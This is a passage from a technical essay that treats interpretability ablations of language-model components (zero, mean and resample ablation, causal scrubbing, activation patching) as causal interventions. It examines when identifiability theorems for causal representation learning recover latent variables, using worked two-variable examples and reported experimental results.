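ẑ = Az + c

where A is an invertible matrix and c is a fixed vector. *Causal Representation Learning from Network Data* (2025) still relies on this kind of step from a polynomial decoder to a linear map with an offset.

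The theorem has two further conditions. First, the values of z must fill some region of the full space, however small. Second, the matrix of the polynomial's coefficients must have full column rank, so that every term can be solved for from the observations. This requires at least as many observed numbers as terms, and the number of terms grows quickly with the polynomial's degree. An activation vector with 4,096 entries could therefore satisfy the second condition for up to 4,095 latent variables if the mixing is linear, but only 89 if quadratic and 27 if cubic. Ahuja and colleagues prove a version for polynomials with few nonzero terms, which needs fewer observations.

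The layers of a transformer are not polynomials. McGrath and colleagues' model, for example, divides activations by their root mean square before the final step. Ahuja and colleagues extend Theorem 1 to functions that a polynomial approximates closely, for which the remixing is approximately linear. Experiments would have to show whether the layers downstream of an ablation are close enough to a polynomial. Ahuja and colleagues' experiments used simulated data and rendered images rather than the activations of a trained network.

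### One constant removes the remaining mixing

Theorem 2 uses an intervention that holds one latent variable, zᵢ, at a constant. The researcher requires one learned coordinate to be constant across the whole interventional dataset. By Theorem 1, this coordinate has the form

ẑₖ = e·zᵢ + (a weighted sum of the other latent variables) + b

In the interventional data, ẑₖ and zᵢ are both constant, so the weighted sum must be constant too. But the other latent variables still vary in every direction. If one of them had a nonzero weight, moving it slightly while keeping the rest still would change the sum. All the weights must therefore be zero, which leaves

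ẑₖ = e·zᵢ + b

The weights are the same in the normal data, so the learned coordinate also measures zᵢ alone there, up to scale and offset. With one such intervention on each latent variable, the researcher can recover all of them up to order, scale and offset, without knowing the constant's value or which latent variable it fixed.

In the two-variable example from the first section, z₁ is standard normal, z₂ = 0.8z₁ + 0.6e, and the observations are

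x₁ = z₁ + z₂,  x₂ = z₁ − z₂

Under do(z₂ = 0), both observations equal z₁, so the difference x₁ − x₂ is 0 in every sample. The only other constant linear combinations of the observations are multiples of this difference. In the normal data the difference is 2z₂, so finding it recovers z₂ up to scale. Under do(z₂ = 3), the difference is always 6, but it is still the only constant combination up to scale. A researcher can find it by looking for a direction in which the interventional data have no variance.

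This calculation also eliminates wrong models that fit the normal data. One has two independent causes, one for x₁ and one for x₂. Holding either cause constant would make x₁ or x₂ constant, but both still vary under do(z₂ = 0). Another uses z₁ and e as the latent variables, but holding either constant would not make x₁ and x₂ equal in every sample, as do(z₂ = 0) does.

Theorem 2 recovers the variables but not the causal arrows between them. In this example, we can find the arrow by comparing variances. Holding z₁ at 0 lowers the variance of z₂ from 1 to 0.36, but holding z₂ at 0 leaves the variance of z₁ at 1, so the arrow runs from z₁ to z₂.

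Ahuja and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data with six or ten latent variables, 200 observed dimensions and quadratic or cubic mixing. They held each latent variable at 2 in turn. Using these interventions to separate the variables raised the average correlation between recovered and true variables from between 0.60 and 0.80 to between 0.95 and 1.00. The simulations with cubic mixing of ten variables broke the rank condition, because such mixing has 286 terms, more than the 200 observed dimensions. Their correlations were still at least 0.97, which suggests that the condition is not always necessary in practice.

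### What the theorem requires of an ablation

Theorem 2 does not require a causal graph or a particular distribution. The latent variables may depend on each other, share hidden common causes or form cycles. This is useful for neural networks, where the prompt is often such a common cause.

The assumptions about support are more demanding:

- The normal and interventional values of z together must fill some region of the full space.
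- While the ablation holds one latent variable constant, the others must fill some region of the remaining dimensions.

If e were always 0 in the example, z₂ would equal 0.8z₁, and holding z₁ constant would make everything constant. Every combination of x₁ and x₂ would then satisfy the requirement, and the variables could not be separated using the data. Successive layers of a network have the same problem, which is another reason to take the latent variables from one layer. Features that are never active together also fail the conditions, because their values lie on separate lines and fill no region. But the values only need to fill a small region, which is a weaker condition than the positive density for every combination of values that many other theorems assume.

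As in the previous section, z describes the edited layer, and the downstream layers act as the mixing function. To count as a do-intervention, the ablation then has to hold a latent variable constant. If two heads contribute to that variable, zeroing only one of them does not hold it constant.

Zeroing a whole attention head may also hold several latent variables constant at once. Extending the argument for Theorem 2 to this case shows only that a constant learned coordinate is some combination of those variables, so they are again identifiable at best as a block. Removing one direction at a time could separate them if each direction corresponds to a latent variable.

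The constant can lie outside the variable's normal range, as long as the equations for x₁ and x₂ still hold at that value. In the example, do(z₂ = 100) makes x₁ − x₂ equal 200 in every sample, and the conclusion is the same. For a network, the layers downstream of the ablation would have to act as the same polynomial on the new activations as on normal ones. The simulations do not test values far outside the normal range. In the simplest one, the latent variables ranged from −5 to 5 and the constant was 2.

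Ahuja and colleagues also prove a weaker theorem for some interventions that leave the target variable dependent on its parents. The section on partial replacements covers this theorem.

### Selecting inputs instead of editing

A researcher can apply Theorem 2 without editing anything, by selecting ordinary data in which one latent variable happens to have a fixed value. This works because the theorem restricts only the support of the other latent variables' distribution. Ahuja and colleagues give the example of selecting images with the same background colour.

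In the two-variable example, selecting the samples with z₂ = 0 again gives x₁ = x₂, and the difference x₁ − x₂ recovers z₂. But the variance of z₁ among these samples is 0.36, compared with 1 under do(z₂ = 0), because knowing z₂ narrows down z₁. Selecting on z₁ lowers the variance of z₂ to 0.36 too, so comparing the variances no longer reveals the direction of the arrow. Selection can therefore replace the ablation for recovering the variables, but not for finding out which one influences the other.

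For a language model, the researcher might collect prompts that share one property, such as the language they are written in, and record the activations from ordinary runs. But the researcher needs a label for the property before knowing how the network encodes it, and prompts with the same label may still differ in the latent variable. A latent variable for "French", for example, might take higher values for text with more French words. The prompts must also vary in every other respect, because if all the French prompts are formal, two latent variables are constant instead of one.

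### Curved mixing needs many constants

If g is smooth but not a polynomial, one constant per latent variable is no longer enough. Suppose the researcher has data from do(z₂ = 0) and the learned coordinate is

ẑ₂ = z₂(1 + z₁²)

This equals 0 whenever z₂ = 0, so it passes the test, but everywhere else it also depends on z₁. Theorem 1 would have ruled it out if the mixing were polynomial, but a general smooth decoder can undo the distortion and reconstruct the data perfectly. Ahuja and colleagues make the general point that each constant restricts the learned coordinate only on the slice of the data where the latent variable has that value.

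A second dataset with z₂ = 1 eliminates this candidate, because the coordinate would equal 1 + z₁² and vary. Others survive. If z₂ ranges from 0 to 1, the coordinate

ẑ₂ = z₂ + 0.5z₂(1 − z₂) sin z₁

is constant at both ends of the range, but in the middle, at z₂ = 0.5, it still varies with z₁ between 0.375 and 0.625. A third constant at 0.5 would expose it.

Theorem 7 bounds the sensitivity of ẑ₂ to each other latent variable, meaning how much ẑ₂ changes per unit change in that variable. This sensitivity is zero at every constant tested. If it changes by at most L per unit of z₂, it can never exceed L times the distance from z₂ to the nearest constant. With enough constants across the range of z₂, the learned coordinate is therefore approximately a function of z₂ alone, although that function may be nonlinear.

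The number of constants can be large. The theorem assumes that they are drawn at random from the normal range. For a latent variable with a range of length 4, L = 1 and a sensitivity of at most 0.1, its formula gives 587 uniform draws for a 95% guarantee. Twenty evenly spaced constants would be enough, because every value would then lie within 0.1 of one of them.

Far fewer were enough for approximate recovery in an experiment with images of two balls, whose coordinates were the latent variables. The table shows the average correlation between recovered and true coordinates, multiplied by 100, both when the coordinates were independent and when the first ball influenced the second.

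| Constants per latent variable | Independent | Linear influence | Nonlinear influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.2 | 42.7 | 34.9 |
| 3 | 72.2 | 73.9 | 65.2 |
| 5 | 88.3 | 83.6 | 77.2 |
| 7 | 88.1 | 85.5 | 81.9 |
| 9 | 87.5 | 84.8 | 81.1 |

Most of the improvement came with the first five constants, and the correlations levelled off below 0.9.

Zero, mean and optimal ablation of the same component could thus serve together as three interventions on one latent variable. This is an inference from Theorem 7 and has not been tested. The researcher knows that all three datasets come from the same component, as the theorem requires. But in models whose average activations are close to zero, zero and the mean are practically the same constant. The theorem also assumes that the constants cover the latent variable's normal range and that the other latent variables keep their normal ranges under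 every intervention. A zero far outside the latent variable's normal range would do little to cover it. Adding constants spread evenly between the component's lowest and highest normal values would do more.

### Theorems that exclude constants

Many other identifiability theorems do not cover do-interventions because their proofs rely on comparing probability densities. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, require every dataset to have positive density at every combination of latent values. In their proofs, they divide one dataset's density by another's and examine how the ratio changes with each variable.

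Without an intervention, the pairs (z₁, z₂) spread over a plane. Setting z₂ to a constant, as in do(z₂ = 0), puts them all on a line. A line has no area, so no density on the plane can describe them. The ratio of the intervened density to the original density would have to be zero off the line and infinite on it.

Buchholz and colleagues compare the logarithms of densities and face the same obstacle. They also show that the exclusion is necessary with nonlinear mixing. Holding variables at constants then breaks their guarantee of recovery up to a linear map, but it causes no such failure with linear mixing. A stochastic hard intervention that draws from a continuous distribution avoids the obstacle because it spreads the data over the whole plane again.

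## Resample ablation as a stochastic hard intervention

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another input, drawn at random and independently of the current one. The replacement varies from run to run, so theorems that exclude interventions with constant values can apply. Whether the data are informative depends on where the other inputs come from.

### Drawing a value from another run

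McGrath and colleagues write the replacement for an activation Z as

z̃ = Z(ũ),  ũ drawn from P(u)

where P(u) is a distribution of inputs. The researcher runs the network on ũ, saves the component's output, and inserts it into the run on the current input. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes a shortcut for a batch of 25 inputs, which shifts the component's activations along the batch so that each input receives the activation of another.

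In a single run this is a do-intervention, because the component holds one fixed value. Over many runs the value is a random draw. Ordinary data have the factor p(z | parents of z) for the component. The replacement comes from an unrelated run, so the current parents carry no information about it, and the factor becomes

q(z) = p(z)

where p(z) is the distribution of z over all inputs. Resampling is therefore a stochastic hard intervention whose new distribution is the one the variable already had. If the researcher draws one value and reuses it in every run, the dataset comes from a do-intervention instead.

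The researcher also has to choose which token position in the other text to take the value from. Li and Janson copy from the same position, which preserves any information about position. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) draws from all positions in its reference prompts. The meaning of "resample ablation" also varies between papers. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) uses the term for copying activations from corrupted inputs. If each corrupted input is a variant of the current one, the draw is not independent, and the next section covers that case.

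### Averaging effects or averaging values

Mean ablation inserts a component's average output, while resample ablation inserts randomly sampled outputs and averages their effects. In the squaring example from the previous section, the component outputs 1 or 7 equally often, so mean ablation always inserts 4 and the network outputs 16. Resampling inserts 1 or 7, so the network outputs 1 or 49, with an average of 25.

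The mean squared error is 1,152 under resampling, compared with 657 under mean ablation, because half the draws match the normal value and the other half change the output by 48. However, resampling inserts only values that the component really takes, whereas the mean, 4, never occurs. McGrath and colleagues consider resampling probably the most principled choice for this reason, although a natural value can still combine unnaturally with the rest of the network.

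Resampling also needs more runs. McGrath and colleagues took replacements from 15 alternative prompts and found that the effect varied substantially between prompts.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* compares replacement values for ablation in a search for GPT-2 small's backup heads, the attention heads that take over when others fail. The simplest method ranks heads by the effect of ablating each one alone. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.60 with zeros, 0.75 with means, 0.69 with resampling and 0.70 with Gaussian draws that matched each dimension's mean and standard deviation. The last two are stochastic hard interventions, and their scores differ by less than the reported uncertainty. For this task, matching the mean and standard deviation seems to have been enough to perform about as well as resampling.

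### Resampling in the two-variable example

In the running example, z₁ is standard normal, z₂ = 0.8z₁ + 0.6e, and the observations are x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₁ − z₂. The table shows the effects of three resampling interventions.

| Dataset | Variance of z₁ | Variance of z₂ | Correlation of z₁ and z₂ | Variance of x₁ | Variance of x₂ | Covariance of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
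| z₂ resampled from its own distribution | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| z₁ resampled from its own distribution | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| z₁ resampled from a distribution with variance 4 | 4 | 2.92 | 0.94 | 13.32 | 0.52 | 1.08 |

Resampling z₂ leaves each latent variable's own distribution unchanged but removes the correlation between them. The variance of x₁ falls by 1.6 and that of x₂ rises by 1.6. This rules out every linear model with independent latent variables, because changing the variance of one latent variable can't raise the variance of one observation and lower that of the other.

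The model with the arrow reversed is also consistent with both datasets. If z₂ influences z₁ and the researcher resampled z₁, the two variables again become independent standard normals. Resampling z₂ alone therefore doesn't determine the direction of the arrow. A second intervention, on z₁, is necessary.

### Variables without parents

Resampling z₁ from its own distribution changes z₁ in almost every run, and z₂ changes with it, but this provides no new information because the distribution of the data stays the same. Since z₁ has no parents, its factor in the joint distribution was already p(z₁), so the intervention leaves that factor unchanged.

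This intervention is empty, so it doesn't count towards the one intervention per variable that the theorems require. Buchholz and colleagues' definition requires an intervention on a variable without parents to change the variable's variance or mean.

Drawing z₁ from a different distribution solves the problem. If that distribution has variance 4, x₁ and x₂ become correlated, and the reversed model fails. In that model, an intervention on z₁ would leave the variance of z₂ at 1, but the variance is 2.92. After an intervention on z₂, z₁ would still rise by an average of 0.8 per unit of z₂, but it rises by 1.10.

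Empty interventions are easy to create in a network. In the toy network from the first section, an input of 2 normally gives H₂ = 7 and an output of 14, and an input of 5 gives H₂ = 16 and an output of 32. If the researcher copies H₂ = 16 into the run on 2, the output is 32, as in the run on 5. Resampling a whole layer makes the rest of the run identical to an ordinary run on another input. The outputs no longer match their inputs, but data recorded downstream of the edit have the same distribution as before. Redrawing a group of latent variables together has the same effect if nothing outside the group influences them.

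In the earlier example of two variables with a common cause, resampling either variable makes the two independent, so neither intervention is empty. But because both variables are standard normal, the two resulting datasets have identical distributions. A causal model that omits the common cause could explain both datasets only as interventions on the same variable. Because the researcher edited two different components, they would have reason to doubt that model.

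### One hard intervention per variable

The main theorems for stochastic hard interventions differ in what they assume about the latent variables and the mixing function.

| Theorem from | Latent variables | Mixing | Hard interventions per variable | Identifiable up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One | Order and scale |
| Varici and colleagues | Any model in which the interventions have distinct effects | Linear | One | Order and scale |
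| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear and Gaussian | Nonlinear | One | Order and scale |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Any model | Nonlinear | Two | Order and an invertible function of each variable |

The first three also require ordinary data. All four recover the causal graph and assume that each intervention changes one latent variable. Applying them to resample ablation is an inference from their conditions. Their experiments use simulated data, images and gene-expression data, not the activations of a trained language model.

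Squires and colleagues compare precision matrices, the inverses of the covariance matrices. If the intervention's target has no parents, the difference between the matrices with and without the intervention has rank 1, so it depends on a single direction in the data. Otherwise the difference has rank 2. In the example, drawing z₁ with variance 4 changes every entry of the precision matrix of x by the same amount, −0.1875. The direction is therefore x₁ + x₂, which equals 2z₁.

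The researcher can find z₂ because resampling makes it independent of its former parents. In the dataset with z₂ resampled, the only combination of x₁ and x₂ that is uncorrelated with x₁ + x₂ is x₁ − x₂, up to scale. This equals 2z₂. Applying the same rule to ordinary data would give x₁ − 9x₂, which equals 6e, so it would recover the noise in z₂ instead of z₂ itself.

The method can require a lot of data. Squires and colleagues used 2,500 to 250,000 samples with simulated models of five latent variables, and 1 million to 100 million with models fitted to gene-expression data, which had smaller coefficients. Running a network again is much easier than obtaining more cells, but each run still takes computing time.

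Varici and colleagues drop the assumption that the latent model is linear. They use the score, the gradient of the log density, because an intervention changes only the score's entries for the target and its parents. Their theorem requires that the change in the target's entry not be proportional to the change in any parent's entry. They prove that hard interventions satisfy this condition whenever each variable is a function of its parents plus independent noise. An earlier version, *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2023), covered only sufficiently nonlinear latent models.

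While these theorems allow unknown targets, *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) studies the easier case in which the researcher knows the targets and the causal graph. Ablation falls between the two, because the researcher knows which component was edited but may not know which latent variable it represents.

### Nonlinear mixing and log densities

The layers downstream of an ablation are nonlinear, so the theorem of Buchholz and colleagues fits them better. It allows any differentiable mixing function that loses no information and embeds the latent space smoothly in the observations.

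The proof compares how likely the same observation x is with and without the intervention. Nonlinear mixing stretches some regions of the latent space and compresses others, which changes the density of x. But it does so by the same factor in both datasets, so the factor cancels when one log density is subtracted from the other. What remains depends only on the latent values behind x. In the example, the two useful interventions give

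z₁ drawn with variance 4:  0.375z₁² − 0.69

z₂ resampled:  0.89z₁² + 0.89z₂² − 2.22z₁z₂ − 0.51

These formulas hold for any mixing function the theorem allows. For example, an observation with z₁ = 2 is 2.24 times as likely under the first intervention as in ordinary data. The first formula contains only z₁ because z₁ has no parents. The second contains both z₁ and z₂ because resampling z₂ removes its dependence on z₁.

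For Gaussian latent variables, each expression is a quadratic function with the same rank structure that Squires and colleagues found in precision matrices. Buchholz and colleagues use this structure to show that one intervention per variable, hard or soft, determines the latent variables up to a linear map (Theorem 3). This leaves the linear problem that Squires and colleagues solved, so hard interventions identify the variables up to order and scale (Theorem 1).

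Buchholz and colleagues show that the result fails if we drop the Gaussian assumption and allow the noise to have any distribution. A feature that is exactly zero on most prompts is not Gaussian, and neither is the component that outputs only 1 or 7.

Resampling a variable from its own distribution also causes a practical problem because it never changes the mean. Buchholz and colleagues recover the latent variables by training a neural network to tell interventional data from ordinary data. They report that without a change in mean, training often fails to find the best solution, even though the theorem still holds. In a test with linear mixing and no changes in mean, the correlation between recovered and true variables averaged 0.05. In their simulations with nonlinear mixing and changes in mean, it averaged between 0.93 and 0.99. Drawing replacements from inputs on which the component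 has a different average would avoid this problem.

### Two hard interventions per variable

If both the latent model and the mixing are unrestricted, von Kügelgen and colleagues require two different hard interventions on each variable. The researcher must know which two datasets share a target, but doesn't need to know what the target is. Ablations can easily meet this requirement if the researcher resamples the same component twice, with values from two different sets of inputs.

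The second intervention helps because neither dataset retains the target's dependence on its parents. Suppose one dataset draws z₂ from a standard normal distribution and the other from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. The difference between their log densities is

z₂ − 0.5

which contains no other latent variable. It gives z₂ for every observation, whatever the mixing function. A single intervention compared with ordinary data gave an expression that also contained z₁.

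How different the two distributions must be depends on the theorem. Von Kügelgen and colleagues require the ratio of the two densities to have a nonzero slope everywhere. Two normal distributions with different means and the same variance satisfy this. If their variances differ, the ratio has a turning point, where the slope is zero, which breaks the condition as stated. Varici and colleagues allow the slope to be zero at isolated points, so any two different normal distributions are sufficient. They also prove a version in which the researcher does not know which datasets share a target, but this version requires observational data.

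The two versions treat variables without parents differently. When the pairs are known, only the two interventional distributions must differ from each other, so resampling z₁ from its own distribution can be one of the pair even though it leaves the ordinary distribution unchanged. When the pairs are unknown, both interventional distributions must also differ from the ordinary one, which rules out this resampling.

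For two latent variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that ordinary data and one hard intervention on each variable are enough, provided the interventions are not "fine-tuned" to the ordinary mechanisms. For each variable, the ratio of its new density to its old one, given its parents, must also have a nonzero slope everywhere. Resampling z₂ in the example violates this condition along the line z₂ = 1.25z₁, so the theorem as stated does not cover even this simple case. In their simulations with two variables, models with the correct graph and targets usually fitted best, and only these models approximately recovered the variables.

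Recovery in this setting leaves each variable's scale unknown, so the researcher can't predict the exact result of setting a variable to a given value. But von Kügelgen and colleagues show that recovery preserves the strength of each causal influence. They measure the influence of one variable on another by cutting the arrow between them, feeding in an independent copy of the cause, and calculating the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and new joint distributions. In the example, cutting the arrow and feeding in the copy is the same as resampling z₂. The divergence is 0.51, and the researcher can calculate it from the two distributions of x without recovering z₁ or z₂.

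### Overlapping targets and superposition

An attention head may carry several latent variables. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) allows hard or soft interventions on any number of variables, with unknown targets and nonlinear mixing. Its theorem shows that if each latent variable is a nonlinear function of its parents plus Gaussian noise, the full causal graph is recoverable and each variable is identifiable up to mixing with its surrounding parents.

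The theorem requires many datasets because the first, second and third derivatives of the log density must vary independently across them. Its formula gives a minimum of eight datasets for two variables joined by an arrow, and the number grows quickly as the graph gains variables and connections. The linear example doesn't meet the derivative condition because its third derivatives are always zero. A researcher could create many datasets by resampling the same heads from different collections of prompts, but would have to check that the resulting changes are varied enough.

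Superposition can make the mixing function non-injective, which none of the theorems above allows. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) partly removes this restriction for linear models. If the variables are non-Gaussian, one perfect intervention on each latent variable is enough to recover the causal graph and the mixing matrix, even when there are more latent variables than observed ones. The method uses higher-order statistics because covariances alone are not enough in this case. The mixing is still not invertible, so a researcher might learn which direction represents each feature but be unable to recover all the feature values from one activation.

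### Choosing the source inputs

The source of replacement activations varies widely in practice. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) takes them from random characters, random tokens and text written by a language model. Each source can give a component a different distribution, so each may be a different stochastic hard intervention.

The choice of source inputs can also turn part of the intervention into a do-intervention. Miller and colleagues note that resampling, like mean ablation, preserves whatever stays the same across the source inputs. If a latent variable has the same value on all of them, resampling holds that variable constant while redrawing the others, and theorems that compare densities no longer apply to the intervention.

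*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranks sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2 by resampling each one, and shows that the sampling rule can greatly change the ranking. Features it calls "shared" made up 4% of the top 50 when it redrew every value, including zeros, and 83% when it redrew only positive values. With a second type of autoencoder, the figures were much closer, at 77.5% and 85%. Only the first rule is a stochastic hard intervention, because the second leaves zeros unchanged, so the current input still determines whether the feature is active.

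For identifiability, it would be reasonable to resample each component from at least two sources on which its average output differs. If the component carries a single latent variable, the intervention would then be informative even if that variable has no parents. This design would also provide the changes in mean that help the algorithm of Buchholz and colleagues, and the pairs of datasets that von Kügelgen and colleagues require. The component's values on the sources should still overlap, to meet the positive-density requirement. Random characters may shift a component's average output a lot, but they are a poor choice if its values on them barely overlap with its values on ordinary text.

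## Replacements that keep some dependence on the input as soft interventions

A replacement activation from an unrelated prompt can be inconsistent with the rest of the input. Many researchers therefore take the replacement from a similar prompt or average over similar prompts, and some only weaken a component. In each case the new value still carries information about the current input, so the ablation is partial and the intervention is soft. Theorems for soft interventions usually guarantee only an estimate that mixes a variable with some of its ancestors. A researcher who applies a theorem for hard interventions to data from these soft interventions can recover the wrong variable.

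### Which dependence survives

Let a component's value be z = f(h, k), where h and k are features of the prompt. In the task where GPT-2 completes a sentence about two people, h could be the sentence template and k the names. The table shows which features still affect z after each edit. A prime marks a value from another prompt.

| Edit | New value of z | Still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Mean per template | Average of f over prompts with the same h | h |
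| Causal scrubbing, one step | f(h, k′), from a random prompt with the same h | h |
| Patching from a matched prompt with random names | f(h, k′) | h |
| Patching from a matched prompt with the names swapped | f(h, swapped k) | h and k |
| Scaling | λf(h, k), with λ other than 0 or 1 | h and k |
| Affine map of the old value | αf(h, k) + β | h and k, unless α = 0 |

A mean per template is constant within each template, so theorems that compare probability densities exclude it, as they exclude do-interventions. If a researcher restricts both the normal and the ablated data to one template, the edit is a do-intervention, and the theorem for constants by Ahuja and colleagues might apply. The same reasoning applies to means per position, where h is the position in the text.

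Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of how a network works. *Causal Scrubbing*, a series of posts from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats an explanation as a claim about which activations a researcher can resample without changing the network's behaviour. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues present the method as an algorithm for evaluating hypotheses about the information in every part of a model. If the hypothesis is that a component matters only through h, the algorithm replaces the component's value with its value on a random prompt that has the same h. Parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis receive values from any random prompt. Geiger and colleagues point out that a full run edits every connection in the network, so theorems about interventions on one variable could apply only to a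 single step.

Suppose h, k and e are independent standard normal variables and

z = h + 0.5k + 0.3e

One scrubbing step gives z = h + 0.5k′ + 0.3e′, which keeps the weight of h at 1 but reduces the weight of the current k from 0.5 to 0. If k had no influence on z, the step would be an empty intervention that leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, like resampling a variable without parents. Causal scrubbing therefore yields the least information for identification when the hypothesis is right.

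Patching from a matched prompt replaces A(x), the component's output on input x, with A(π(x)), where π changes one aspect of the input and keeps the rest. Li and Janson give the example "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", in which π replaces the names with random ones. The new value no longer depends on the original names, but it still depends on the template. If π instead swaps Mary and John, anyone who knows the rule can recover the original names from the new ones, so the patch may not remove any information. Averaging the component's output over all the altered prompts gives a single constant, which removes the remaining dependence and makes the replacement a do-intervention.

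A replacement that preserves more information can still increase the loss more. Li and Janson compared different ablations of GPT-2's components on this task. For the median component, the increase in loss from the best constant was 88.9% of the increase from matched prompts and 17.7% of the increase from independent resampling. Matched prompts therefore did slightly more damage than the best constant, even though they preserve information that a constant removes. Li and Janson explain that a replacement can do harm by inserting misleading or inconsistent information as well as by deleting information.

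Scaling multiplies every dependence by λ and removes none. Replacing z with the affine map αz + β is a do-intervention if α = 0, a shift if α = 1 and β is not zero, and otherwise a soft intervention that changes how strongly z depends on its parents. If z is a vector, the map is Mz + b with a matrix M, and it erases exactly the directions that M sends to zero. A researcher can also replace the mechanism itself with an affine function of its inputs, which keeps the dependence on every input with a nonzero weight but makes it linear.

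### A parent can hide in its child

In the two-variable example, z₁ is standard normal and z₂ = 0.8z₁ + 0.6e. Suppose an ablation halves the link:

z₂ = 0.4z₁ + 0.6e

Now take any number c and define u = z₂ + cz₁. Without the ablation,

u = (0.8 + c)z₁ + 0.6e

and with it,

u = (0.4 + c)z₁ + 0.6e

The ablation is therefore also a soft intervention on u, and it lowers the weight of z₁ by 0.4, as it does for z₂. An intervention on z₁ leaves the equations for both u and z₂ unchanged. A model with the variables z₁ and u, and with u − cz₁ in place of z₂ in the mixing function, therefore fits every dataset exactly as well as the true model. The one exception is c = −0.8, because u would then normally have no parent and the ablation would give it one, which the usual definition of an intervention forbids.

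*Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (Zhang, Squires and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about general soft interventions, where adding a parent to its child always gives another valid explanation. Adding a child to its parent does not work. If an estimate of the parent z₁ contained some of its child z₂, an intervention on z₂ would change the estimate's distribution. But z₁ has no parents, so its distribution should change only under interventions on z₁ itself. The estimate of a variable can therefore include its ancestors but not its descendants.

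### What soft interventions can recover

The theorems differ in which mixing functions they allow and which effects of an intervention they use. Those in the first four rows of the table require observational data and at least one intervention on each latent variable.

| Theorem | Latent variables | Mixing | Recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varici and colleagues, Theorem 1 | Any model | Linear | Ancestor relations, and each variable up to mixing with its ancestors |
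| Varici and colleagues, Theorem 2 | Nonlinear enough | Linear | The full graph, and each variable up to mixing with its surrounding parents |
| Buchholz and colleagues, Theorem 2 | Linear and Gaussian | Nonlinear | Ancestor relations |
| Zhang and colleagues, Theorems 1 and 2 | Nonlinear enough | Polynomial | Ancestor relations or the full graph, and which interventions share a target |
| Ahuja and colleagues, Theorem 3 | Any model with bounded ranges | Polynomial | Blocks of variables |

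Theorem 1 of Varici and colleagues requires an intervention to change the score differently for the target and for each of its parents. They show that in a linear Gaussian model this means changing the weight of every parent. The scrubbing step above fails this condition because it leaves the weight of h at 1. The variable z − h has no h in its equation before or after the step, so a model without an arrow from h fits the data equally well. Random-name patching has the same problem in this example. Scaling meets the condition because it changes every nonzero weight. If h and k were correlated, scrubbing could meet it too, because a prompt with the same h would then tend to have a similar k.

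Theorem 2 gives a better result because nonlinear mechanisms can reveal each parent separately. In a linear model, an intervention changes the parents' total contribution by a single weighted sum, and a remixed variable can stand in for that sum. Suppose a influences b, and both influence c:

c = 0.6a + 0.8b + noise

A soft intervention changes this to

c = 0.4a + 0.4b + noise

Define b̂ = b + 0.5a and ĉ = c − 0.2a. Then ĉ = 0.8b̂ + noise normally and 0.4b̂ + noise after the intervention. There is no arrow from a to ĉ, although a directly influences c in the true model. This is why soft interventions in linear models reveal each variable's ancestors but not which of them are its direct parents.

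Theorem 2 rules this out by requiring the changes in the score to span as many dimensions as the number of parents plus one. In a linear Gaussian model, they never span more than two. Varici and colleagues prove that mechanisms built from two-layer neural networks with sigmoid units satisfy the requirement if, for each variable, the weight matrix before or after the intervention has rank equal to the number of parents. But nonlinearity alone is not enough. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, c has mean (a + b)², and the intervention changes only its variance. Both parents affect c only through a + b, so replacing b with a + b again removes the arrow from a to c.

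Even when Theorem 2 applies, surrounding parents stay mixed into the estimates. In a chain a → b → c, mixing a into the estimate of b would require a new arrow from a to c, which the recovered graph rules out. If a already influences c directly, the mixing requires no new arrow and can't be detected.

Buchholz and colleagues allow nonlinear mixing, but their theorem for soft interventions recovers only the ancestor relations. They emphasise that the full graph, the weights and the latent variables remain unidentified even if the mixing is linear. Their theorem excludes interventions that change only a variable's noise. The argument about z − h suggests a stricter rule in practice, that an intervention should change the weight of every parent, because leaving even one unchanged can hide that parent. Once their method has recovered the latent variables up to a linear map, the remaining mixing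 is linear, and Theorem 1 of Varici and colleagues could then separate each variable from everything except its ancestors.

Zhang and colleagues look for linear combinations of the variables whose distribution changes under only one intervention. They assume that no linear combination can cancel an intervention's effect on certain downstream variables. The two-variable example violates this assumption because an intervention on z₁ does not change z₂ − 0.8z₁ = 0.6e. A quadratic mechanism can satisfy it. If z₂ = z₁² + noise and z₁ has mean 0, the mean of z₂ + cz₁ equals the variance of z₁ for every c, so changing that variance changes the mean of every such combination.

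The variables remain mixed, but Zhang and colleagues prove that their model can still predict combinations of interventions that nobody has tried. They tested this on gene-expression data from about 100,000 cells in which researchers had activated one or two of 105 genes. After training on unperturbed cells and single-gene interventions, the model predicted 112 two-gene interventions with an average R² of 0.98 over all genes and 0.88 over the 20 genes that changed most. For some pairs, however, it generated the wrong subpopulations of cells. A similar model might predict the effect of ablating two components from separate ablations of each, without recovering the latent variables, but the experiment does not test this.

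For unrestricted mixing, Varici and colleagues cite a theorem by Jin and Syrgkanis that uses two soft interventions per variable. The researcher must know which two share a target. The theorem then guarantees recovery of the full graph, and of each variable up to mixing with its surrounding parents. Scaling the same component by two different factors could supply such a pair of interventions.

### Ranges that no longer depend on the parents

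Theorem 3 of Ahuja and colleagues can give a stronger guarantee than identification up to mixing with ancestors because it uses the range of values a variable takes instead of its density. They illustrate it with images of two balls in a box. Normally the position of the first ball restricts where the second can be. An intervention that weakens this influence may let the second ball appear anywhere in the box, wherever the first one is, even if the first ball's position still makes some places more likely than others.

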